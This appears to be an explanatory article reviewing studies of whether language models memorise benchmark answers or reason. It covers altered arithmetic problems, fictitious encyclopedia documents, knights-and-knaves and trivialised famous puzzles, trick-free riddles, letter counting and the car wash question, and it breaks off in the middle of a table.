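A template can only produce more sums of the same shape, so a model that has memorised the method for the toy problem will pass. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) avoided this by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would give him a $24 profit. The answer is $44. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, and the researchers kept the set private so that it couldn't leak into training data.

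They took more care than Mirzadeh and colleagues to match the difficulty of the originals, keeping the number of steps and the size of the answers similar. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have seen it, did about equally well on both sets.

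The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Most sizes and versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops. The correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), but it links the drop to signs that a model had seen the questions before, which GSM-Symbolic did not do.

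Even so, Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, none of which it can have memorised. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can have both an inflated score and real ability. They also found that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. It seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone, so they suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

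### Right answers with no working

If a model writes out its steps, a reader can check whether they lead to the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026) tested three small reasoning models on 250 GSM8K problems in eleven languages, cutting off their written reasoning at different points and making them answer immediately. With no written reasoning, the largest model was right on its first try about a fifth of the time in English, French and Chinese. As more of the reasoning was restored, many answers became right before the text had mentioned the solution.

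The researchers call this latent reasoning, meaning calculation inside the model that doesn't appear in its text. Memory is another obvious explanation for the early right answers, since GSM8K has long been public. Such answers almost vanished on competition problems from 2024 and 2025. The researchers attribute this to the problems' difficulty, but newer problems have also had less time to enter the training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model calculated its GSM8K answers or recalled them.

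That is why they ran the test with a changed number or changed wording. In English, the largest model mostly recalculated its answers. Without written steps, the smallest model returned the old answer to 52 per cent of the altered questions in Swahili and 31 per cent in English. It solved 45 per cent of the reworded questions in Swahili and 70 per cent in English.

This is how a model would behave if it relied on memory in languages it knew poorly. When the smallest model could write out its steps in Swahili, it gave the old answer only 19 per cent of the time. The comparison between languages is rough, however, because the researchers kept only the questions a model had already answered correctly in each language, so the questions differed from one language to another.

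### Documents about places that don't exist

Unlike school sums, encyclopedia articles contain many facts worth remembering. A model asked about the Apollo programme may answer from the article in front of it or from what it learned in training. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applied the template method to this kind of text.

They took the introductions of 100 articles, nearly all from Wikipedia, on subjects such as space missions, companies, earthquakes and famous scientists, and paired each with twelve questions. They then made ten fictitious copies of every document, with new people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. Rules kept each copy coherent. If an article reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Events stayed in the same order, and numbers stayed close enough to the originals to avoid impossible details,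 such as a person living to 800. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and fifteen people checked them over about 200 hours, changing almost half of the questions or answers.

The four types of question required finding a fact stated in the document, doing arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or making some other inference. Independently of type, the replacements changed the answer to a third of the questions and left it the same for another third. The remaining third had no answer in the document, so the model should decline to answer. The models had to use only the document and reply in a single line.

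The table covers the questions that needed reasoning. The last column shows how many of a model's wrong answers about the fictitious documents repeated the answer from the corresponding real document.

| Model | Answer changes: points gained or lost | Answer stays the same: points gained or lost | Wrong answers that repeat the real-world one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −8.1 | −3.2 (not significant) | 1.0% |
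| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0 | −3.3 | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −8.0 | +0.4 (not significant) | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | −6.5 | −0.5 (not significant) | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6 | −1.6 (not significant) | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.5 | −4.2 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +1.5 (not significant) | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 (not significant) | 2.0% |

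All nine models did worse by a similar amount when the answer changed. Most lost more on the general inference questions, often around 10 points, than on arithmetic or dates. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that this is because standard training and tests contain a lot of arithmetic, while inferences follow less regular patterns. When the answer stayed the same, only three models lost a significant amount.

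Models that only recited would lose far more than 7 points, and their wrong answers would be the real-world ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 325 wrong answers to the 3,000 reasoning questions with changed answers, and only about half a dozen of those were the real-world answer.

The invented names might have hidden some recall, because "Velanthor" gives a model no cue to the real country. Tighidet and colleagues therefore tested four models on versions that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The share of wrong answers that repeated the real-world answer stayed between 2 and 3.2 per cent.

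Familiar material still helped the models somehow. Unfamiliar names may be harder to keep apart in a long document, but then scores on the questions with unchanged answers should have fallen about as much. For most models they didn't, although these were different questions and may have been easier. Memory may also make up for faulty reasoning. If a model misreads one of two dates in a real article but already knows how long the war lasted, it may still give the right number. In the fictitious version, the same mistake produces a new wrong number instead of the old answer, so it would lower the score without showing up in the last column. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

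Some of the change is also noise. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a question about a real document correctly, it got the fictitious version wrong 5.5 per cent of the time. When it answered the fictitious version correctly, it got the real one wrong 2.1 per cent of the time. The loss of a few points is the net result of many answers changing in both directions, so we can't tell from it which answers came from memory.

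Several follow-up tests failed to find a single cause. Among questions with unchanged answers, one model did significantly worse when only the names changed, and another when only the numbers and dates changed. OLMo 3, whose training data are public, did not show larger drops on documents whose names appear more often in those data. Written reasoning raised its accuracy by 15 points on the real documents and 12.6 on the fictitious ones, so it did not close the gap. Most of the models tested on partly altered documents were least accurate when 50 to 80 per cent of the details were replaced. Such documents may be harder than fully altered ones because they contradict things the model knows, but the differences in accuracy were under one point.

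### Facts that a model stores but cannot use

These tests check whether a model relies on memory when it should work out the answer. A model can also fail to produce a fact it has memorised.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this with fictional biographies in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023). They invented 100,000 people, each with a date and place of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work, and trained small models from scratch on the biographies. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the texts but answered fewer than one in ten of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, differing in wording and sentence order, the models answered about 97 per cent correctly.

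Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity and found that varied biographies led a model to attach a fact, such as the employer, directly to the person's name. With a single biography containing the same facts, the model tended to need the preceding sentences as well, much as someone may have to sing a song from the beginning to reach a particular line. Reciting a text word for word is therefore weak evidence that a model can use what the text contains.

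The models in that experiment were small and trained on artificial text, but large commercial models have a milder form of the problem. Google Research's *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model never stored from those it stored but can't recall. The strongest models it covers, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested but failed to recall many of them when asked directly. Rare facts and questions that reverse the order in which a fact is usually stated caused the most trouble. The models recalled many of the facts they had missed when allowed to reason before answering.

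Written reasoning can thus improve a score by helping a model remember as well as by helping it calculate. A wrong answer to a factual question also doesn't show that the fact was missing from the training data. MemoReason avoids that ambiguity on its fictitious documents, because the text contains every invented fact a model needs.

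## Logic puzzles changed slightly or made trivial

A logic puzzle needs even less knowledge than a school sum, since its solution depends only on who knows or says what. In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) changed the names and dates in a famous one, "Cheryl's Birthday". They work with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and wanted to know whether GPT-4 could be trusted with careful economic reasoning.

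In the puzzle, which went viral in 2015, Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday but is sure that Bernard doesn't know it either. Bernard answers that he now knows it, and Albert says that he now does too.

| Month in the original | Month in the new version | Possible days |
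|---|---|---|
| May | October | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | January | 17, 18 |
| July | April | 14, 16 |
| August | December | 14, 15, 17 |

The solution takes three steps:

1. The days 18 and 19 each appear only once, so Bernard would have known the birthday at once if Cheryl had told him either number. Albert is sure this didn't happen, so his month can't be May or June.
2. That leaves two dates in July and three in August. Bernard now knows the answer, so his day isn't 14, which is possible in both months.
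3. The remaining dates are 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Albert knows the answer too, so his month isn't August. The birthday is 16 July.

With the new months, the same steps lead to 16 April.

GPT-4 solved the original puzzle in all three attempts, with a different explanation each time. On the new version, it gave a wrong date in the first two attempts and the correct date, 16 April, in the third, but without a sound argument. In the first two attempts it ruled out May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle.

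Those two months are the best evidence of recitation here, since they can only have come from the old text. But GPT-4 wasn't only reciting. In its first attempt it correctly crossed out both January dates, but it crossed out only one of the three October dates and ended up with 17 December. It seems to have applied only part of the method to the new dates.

The experiment is very small, with one puzzle and six attempts. The new names also made the puzzle harder to follow. According to Perez-Cruz and Shin's *Online annex*, Cheryl became Jonnie, Albert became John and Bernard became Jon. Many people would struggle to keep track of what John knows about what Jon knows. The researchers didn't test whether asking for step-by-step reasoning would help, because they wanted to know if GPT-4 was reliable without extra prompting.

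GPT-4's three explanations of the original puzzle show why written steps can be misleading evidence of reasoning. They were fluent, correct and differently worded, and Perez-Cruz and Shin saw no sign of rote learning in them. But the web has many explanations of this puzzle, so a model can vary the wording even if it can't apply the argument to other dates. Perez-Cruz and Shin also expected later models to solve Jonnie's version once their own paper was online.

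### Knights and knaves

Measuring how much of a model's performance depends on memory takes more than a single famous puzzle. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used knights and knaves puzzles, which a program can generate, solve and alter in any quantity. In these puzzles, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say.

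In a made-up example, Ava says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." A solution has to make every knight's statement true and every knave's statement false. If Ava is a knight, her statement is true, so Ben is a knave and his statement is false, as required. If Ava is a knave, her statement is false, so Ben is a knight. But then his statement that both are knights would have to be true, and it isn't, because Ava is a knave. So Ava must be the knight and Ben the knave.

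In the changed version, Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave." If Ava is a knight, Ben is a knave who has told the truth, which is impossible. If Ava is a knave, Ben is a knight and his statement is true. The answer is reversed, but finding it takes the same kind of reasoning. The table shows whether each of the four possibilities is consistent with the statements in each version.

| Ava | Ben | Fits the original | Fits the changed version |
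|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | No, Ava's statement is false | No, Ava's statement is false |
| Knight | Knave | Yes | No, Ben's statement is true |
| Knave | Knight | No, Ben's statement is false | Yes |
| Knave | Knave | No, Ava's statement is true | No, Ava's statement is true |

Xie and colleagues generated puzzles with two to eight people. There are about 10^24 different eight-person puzzles of this kind, far too many to store. Their program could replace a whole statement or part of one, in a way that changed the solution but kept the difficulty similar. It could also change the wording without changing the logic, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements.

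### A score for memorisation

Xie and colleagues reason that a student who has memorised the practice questions will do well on those questions and badly on slightly altered ones. Their score, LiMem, combines the two:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a change. LiMem is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves in their original form but not after the change.

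Two hypothetical models each solve 90 out of 100 puzzles. When one statement in each puzzle is changed, the first model still solves 27 of those 90 and the second still solves 81.

| | Accuracy | Consistency ratio | LiMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 27/90 = 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Second model | 0.9 | 81/90 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The first model looks like a memoriser. Xie and colleagues point out that a low LiMem indicates reasoning only if accuracy is high. For example, a third model that solved only ten puzzles, and only one of those ten after they were changed, would also score 0.09.

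Careless mistakes also raise the score. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle, old or new, with probability *p*. It will solve the original and then miss the altered version with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which can be as high as 0.25. A LiMem of 0.2 could therefore come entirely from unreliable reasoning. A tester can check for this by calculating the score on puzzles the model has never seen, as Xie and colleagues did.

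### Memorising and improving together

The researchers then made Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini memorise puzzles by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples. Each model usually received 1,000 puzzles of one size and went through them several times. The examples included worked steps in one version of the experiment and gave only the answers in the other.

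Both models memorised a great deal. GPT-4o-mini scored almost perfectly on its three-person and five-person training puzzles. On the eight-person training puzzles, LiMem reached about 0.5, twice what careless mistakes could produce, and it was generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones. Changing a puzzle's logic hurt performance more than changing its wording, as we would expect if the models recognise a puzzle even when it is paraphrased.

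Saying that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth reduced accuracy far more than the other changes to the wording. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's LiMem was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. The reversed puzzle is a counterfactual task, like adding in base 9, and the result is a poor measure of memorised answers. A model that ignored the new definitions but otherwise reasoned perfectly would score zero, because an assignment that fits the usual definitions can never fit the reversed ones.

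As the models memorised puzzles, they also got better at ones they hadn't seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on both smaller and larger ones. In the clearest case, GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, then solved 52 per cent of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Guessing would succeed once in 256 tries, and the 10,000 training puzzles are a negligible part of the 10^24 possible ones.

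LiMem could rise while the models became more robust because, during training, the number of solved training puzzles grew faster than the share of them that failed after a change fell. In an invented example, a model at first solves 40 of 100 training puzzles and fails on 32 of those 40 after a change. Later it solves all 100 and fails on 50 after a change. LiMem rises from 0.32 to 0.5, while the number of puzzles the model still solves after a change rises from 8 to 50.

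In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the same examples produced both memorisation and reasoning, so signs of memorisation in a perturbation test should not automatically be treated as evidence against reasoning, as they often are. The size of the drop in accuracy after a puzzle is changed shows how much of the original score depended on memory, and the remaining accuracy shows what the model can do without it. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from school arithmetic problems, and small networks trained on arithmetic can memorise their examples first and generalise later.

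Xie and colleagues tried to rule out that the improvement was itself a kind of recall. They fine-tuned Llama on puzzles after making every answer wrong by switching at least one person's identity. Llama still improved on new puzzles, which it couldn't have done by memorising correct solutions. Many of the wrong answers were right about some of the people, so Llama could still learn from them. It may also have learned how to lay out an answer. GPT-4o-mini, however, improved only when half or fewer of the answers were wrong.

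The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the activity in Llama's middle layers, and it separated true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. It did worse on the same model before fine-tuning, which suggests that training on answers alone had taught Llama to represent whether statements were true. However, the researchers scored the classifier on the same examples they had used to fit it, which tends to overstate its accuracy.

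A single model can also recall the answer to one puzzle and work out the answer to another. Xie and colleagues tried to predict which of the training puzzles Llama had solved it would still solve after they were changed. They could do this moderately well from the model's internal activity (0.70, where chance is 0.5) and slightly less well from features of the text, such as its words and length (0.63). They found no clear rule for when the model relied on memory.

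### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Xie and colleagues kept the difficulty of each puzzle about the same, so a model could still fail an altered puzzle because the logic was hard. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided this by changing each of 97 well-known puzzles just enough to make its answer obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

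One of the puzzles is about chameleons of three colours on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

| | Famous puzzle | Trivial version |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 13 | 15 |
| Yellow | 15 | 15 |
| Maroon | 17 | 17 |
| Can they all end up one colour? | No | Yes |

The original puzzle needs a small proof. Each meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colours unchanged or alters it by three. If all the chameleons end up one colour, there are none of the other two colours, so the initial difference between those two must have been a multiple of three. The initial differences are 2, 2 and 4, so this can't happen. In the trivial version, every purple chameleon meets a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

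For 64 of the trivial puzzles, the researchers also wrote a control that kept the logic but changed the setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. If a model can solve this version but not the one about chameleons, it can handle the logic, and the familiar text probably misled it.

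The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The last three columns cover only the 64 puzzles with a control.

| Model | All 97: famous | All 97: trivial | 64: famous | 64: trivial | 64: trivial, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
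| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones. The reasoning models' scores fell less than GPT-4o's, but still by between 13 and 31 points.

The errors often repeated the famous solution. Four people checked the answers for material left over from the original puzzle and found some in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 38 of o1's. In 31 of GPT-4o's answers and 22 of o1's, the model wrongly gave almost exactly the original solution, sometimes without mentioning that the question was different. The researchers call this "delirium".

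In a well-known riddle, two ducks are in front of a duck, two are behind a duck and one is in the middle, and the answer is three. In the trivial version, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, so there are five ducks. o1 still answered three, and said that "the chicken" was one duck's nickname.

On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but for a poor reason. It applied the original puzzle's proof to the new numbers, found that the proof no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. Its reasoning left out the direct solution, which is to pair up the purple and yellow chameleons. o1 had recalled a method rather than an answer, and a test that graded only the final answer would have missed this.

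All nine models that took the control scored 5 to 19 points higher on it than on the trivial versions with the familiar wording. Malek and colleagues take this as evidence that memory of the originals caused many of the failures. However, the way they built the two sets exaggerates the gap. They told the puzzle writers to keep editing each trivial version until large models got it wrong, but they kept a rewritten puzzle for the control only if the model that had rewritten it could solve it.

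The scores on the control are also surprisingly low. o1 got 41 per cent of the questions wrong, even though the answers were supposed to be obvious and there was no famous text to copy. The football fans may still resemble the chameleons so closely that o1 repeats the old proof, or some of the questions may be less obvious than their writers thought, which is hard to judge without scores from people.

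Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, took more care to avoid unclear questions. They wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and reworded any variant to which a model gave a logically valid but unintended answer. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, where they also scored below people. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

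### Whether the model suspects a misprint

A more charitable explanation for these errors is that the model could solve the question as written, but treats the change as a mistake and answers the original puzzle out of misplaced helpfulness. A person who receives a famous puzzle with one number wrong may also assume that the sender copied it badly, and answer the puzzle the sender probably meant. Changing 13 chameleons to 15, for example, looks just like a typing mistake.

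Some reasoning models dismiss the change to a puzzle and solve the familiar version instead. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, describe a model that took the words "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. In another question, about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, a reasoning model decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, which turned the question into the famous one where rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence. A model without long written reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same.

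Jang and colleagues tried to separate misreading a changed condition from reading it correctly and then disregarding it. They counted only the attempts in which the first paragraphs of reasoning showed that the model had read the condition correctly, and calculated how many of those ended in a right answer. On altered problems from a mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B read the condition correctly in 82 per cent of attempts, and gave the right answer in 49 per cent of those. The figures for an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, were 76 and 59 per cent. The margins of error are about seven points, so the two models may not really differ. Both often failed after reading the condition correctly, though some of those failures must be ordinary mistakes, because competition problems are hard even when unaltered.

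Malek and colleagues' control doesn't show whether models suspect a misprint or simply recite the original answer. Both explanations predict better scores in a new setting, because a question about, say, football fans doesn't look like a miscopied puzzle. The details of the wrong answers are more helpful. In one puzzle, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kilograms have to cross a river with 20 kilograms of supplies. The boat carries 100 kilograms in the original puzzle and 300 in the trivial version, enough for everyone to cross at once. Given the trivial version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, got 290 and noted that this was within the limit. It then said that they couldn't all go together and proposed five crossings, one of which put 170 kilograms in the boat.

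If Claude had treated the 300-kilogram limit as a misprint for 100, it would have planned trips for a boat too small to carry 170 kilograms. Instead, it kept the old plan but applied the new limit. A suspected misprint is an equally poor explanation for GPT-4's attempts at the birthday puzzle, since "October" is not a plausible typo for "May". Suspected misprints probably account for some failures, especially where one digit has changed, but in these two cases the models seem to have only partly adapted a familiar solution.

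Even if a model treats the change as a misprint, it should mention the change when it answers the original question. A careful person would point out the difference or answer both versions. A tester could state that the wording is deliberate and ask the model to list the differences from the famous puzzle before solving the changed version. If the errors disappeared, the model could solve the trivial version all along. The Tower of Hanoi example suggests that a plain statement won't always be enough.

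### Riddles without a trick in 2026

In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues tried the same idea on newer models. They collected thirty riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In a typical riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the dates no longer need a trick to explain them. Each of nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

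The table's second column shows how many of the thirty riddles a model could complete almost word for word after seeing the first 40 per cent of each.

| | Riddles recalled | Correct: real riddle | Correct: trick removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
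| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the riddles without the trick, while people did much better. In 91 per cent of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 can work out that three days after Friday is Monday, so it scored low because it chose a poor approach, not because it can't count days.

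Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is rational, since nearly every text that reads like a riddle has one. They answer that, whatever we call the behaviour, the models didn't check whether the particular question needed a trick. This is a good answer if the test is meant to measure that checking. But the wording of the questions encourages the mistake. For example, one includes "How is this possible?" after describing a cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves three days later, which needs no explanation.

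People mostly took the same odd questions literally, but the researchers had left out the few answers from people who already knew a riddle. Unlike the models, the remaining participants had no famous original to confuse with the altered one. A fairer comparison would test people who know the riddles by heart. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning and explain their answers in one sentence. Extended reasoning might well have helped, since the performance of reasoning models in Malek and colleagues' study generally dropped less than that of the others.

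The *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (May 2026), a personal project, gave 94 short prompts, including modified riddles, to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models still got different results on only a handful of the prompts. They may have all passed or all failed each of the others, so this result alone doesn't show that such questions have become easy for them.

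The recall test links the errors to memory more directly than the scores alone do. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the version without the trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and did almost equally well on the originals, but it solved 86 per cent of the altered ones, compared with 35 per cent for Claude. Like the fine-tuned models that learned to solve new knights-and-knaves puzzles while memorising old ones, Gemini could remember a riddle and still solve an altered version of it.

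## Counting letters and going to the car wash

Language models also get trivial questions wrong when the questions don't resemble a famous puzzle. Two such questions became popular tests. One asks how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry", and models often answered two instead of three. The other asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and models often answered "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed.

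### Why letters are hard to count

Before a language model receives any text, a separate program cuts it into tokens and passes each one on as a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the usual method, byte-pair encoding, chooses tokens by how often pieces of text occur. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry". The numbers don't encode the tokens' spelling, so to count the *r*s, the model needs to have learned that the first token contains one, the second none and the third two, and then has to add them up.

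A model can learn spellings from its training text, but it has to learn them separately for many tokens. Capitals, spaces and punctuation change how a word splits into tokens, and sixteen ways of writing "strawberry" involve 22 different GPT-4 tokens. The problem extends to other words, and *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often miscounted the *r*s in a random sample of 7,790 English words.

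Rabe and colleagues tested the token explanation by training two small models on the same text, one of which also received information about the letters in each token. That model counted letters correctly 27.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.6 per cent for the other. It also found three *r*s in "strawberry", while the other found two. The letter information helped, but the model that had it still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, so spelling can't be the only difficulty. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word split into tokens.

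A wrong count is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, because the model may not know the spelling, or may know it and lose count. Reading letters is a task demand that people who can read hardly notice.

### Counting letters in invented words

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues used letter counting as a preliminary check in their study of shopping agents, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026). They asked six models five questions, each 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with reasoning set to high. Three of the questions used invented words.

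| Question | Answer | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* in "raspberry" | 3 | 81.8% | 100% |
| *w* in "waspbewwy" | 3 | 53.0% | 96.8% |
| *w* in "raspberry" | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| *s* in "laspbelly" | 1 | 77.8% | 100% |
| *b* in "baspbebbby" | 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |
| All five | | 80.3% | 99.3% |

The researchers included "raspberry" because a model might have memorised its answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 was right 95 times out of 100 on "raspberry" and never on the invented word "waspbewwy". Novelty alone doesn't explain that failure, since the model was right 99 and 90 times on the other two invented words. GPT-5.4-mini got "raspberry" right only five times, so it evidently had no reliable memory of the answer.

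Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no mistakes with reasoning on or off. Even with reasoning off, Sonnet spelled the word out in 87 per cent of replies and Haiku in 100 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and less than 1 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. Writing the letters separately gets round the token problem, because the model can then read them one by one. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 77 to 100 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini's from 33 to 96 per cent.

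Five questions are a small test, but no model can have stored the number of *b*s in "baspbebbby". The high scores are good evidence that these models can count the letters in a new word if they spell it out first.

### Walk or drive

The car wash question doesn't depend on spelling. A Mastodon user posted it on 15 February 2026, after Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all recommended walking.

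A few days later, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that provides access to models, reported a larger test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. According to a summary on daily.dev, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive" on the first try, and five did so ten times out of ten, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 per cent chose "drive". The question is evidently less trivial than it looks, though some of the people who chose "walk" may have read it carelessly.

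Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro gave the right answer, to drive, but for a reason unrelated to needing the car at the car wash. According to Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, their explanation was that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive, which would apply equally to a trip for a cup of coffee.

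The models can't have recalled their wrong answers from reading the question in training, because it was only days old and their training had already finished. If they had read it, the answer given with it would most likely have been "drive", since that is the point of the question. But they could have learned a more general association between short distances and walking from the many texts that advise people to walk when a place is close.

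### Stating the goal first

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) provides evidence against another possible explanation, that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Jo changed the distance in the question to 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. Some prompts required the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Others described the user and mentioned that her car was in the driveway.

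| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0% |
| Told to act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and her car | 30% |
| Adviser, stating the situation and task first | 85% |
| Adviser, with both | 95% |
| Adviser, with both and further background | 100% |

Giving the model facts about the car helped much less than making it state the task. In the condition where it scored 85 per cent, the model described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. When Jo followed the bare question by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. That follow-up is a strong hint, but it probably wouldn't have worked on a model that didn't know what happens at a car wash.

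In about a tenth of the failures, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One reply told the user to drive through the wash bay on arrival, as if the car would already be there.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same ten-line prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right all 100 times. When the same steps were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, the model scored 0 per cent with one user profile and 30 per cent with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, one reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the steps and ended by telling the user to drive.

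That explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, and Jo didn't test the instructions separately. Jo also didn't give Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so the model's perfect score may be due as much to its being newer as to the method. Each study covers one question and one family of models.

### Whether distance decides the answer

If a model is following the pattern "short distance, so walk", its answer should change as the distance grows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven open models at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured how probable each model made the two possible answers when it had to reply at once, and calculated

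s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score favours walking. They also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to choose based on distance. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Score at 10 m: car wash | Score at 10 m: coffee | Prefers driving from: car wash | Prefers driving from: coffee |
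|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
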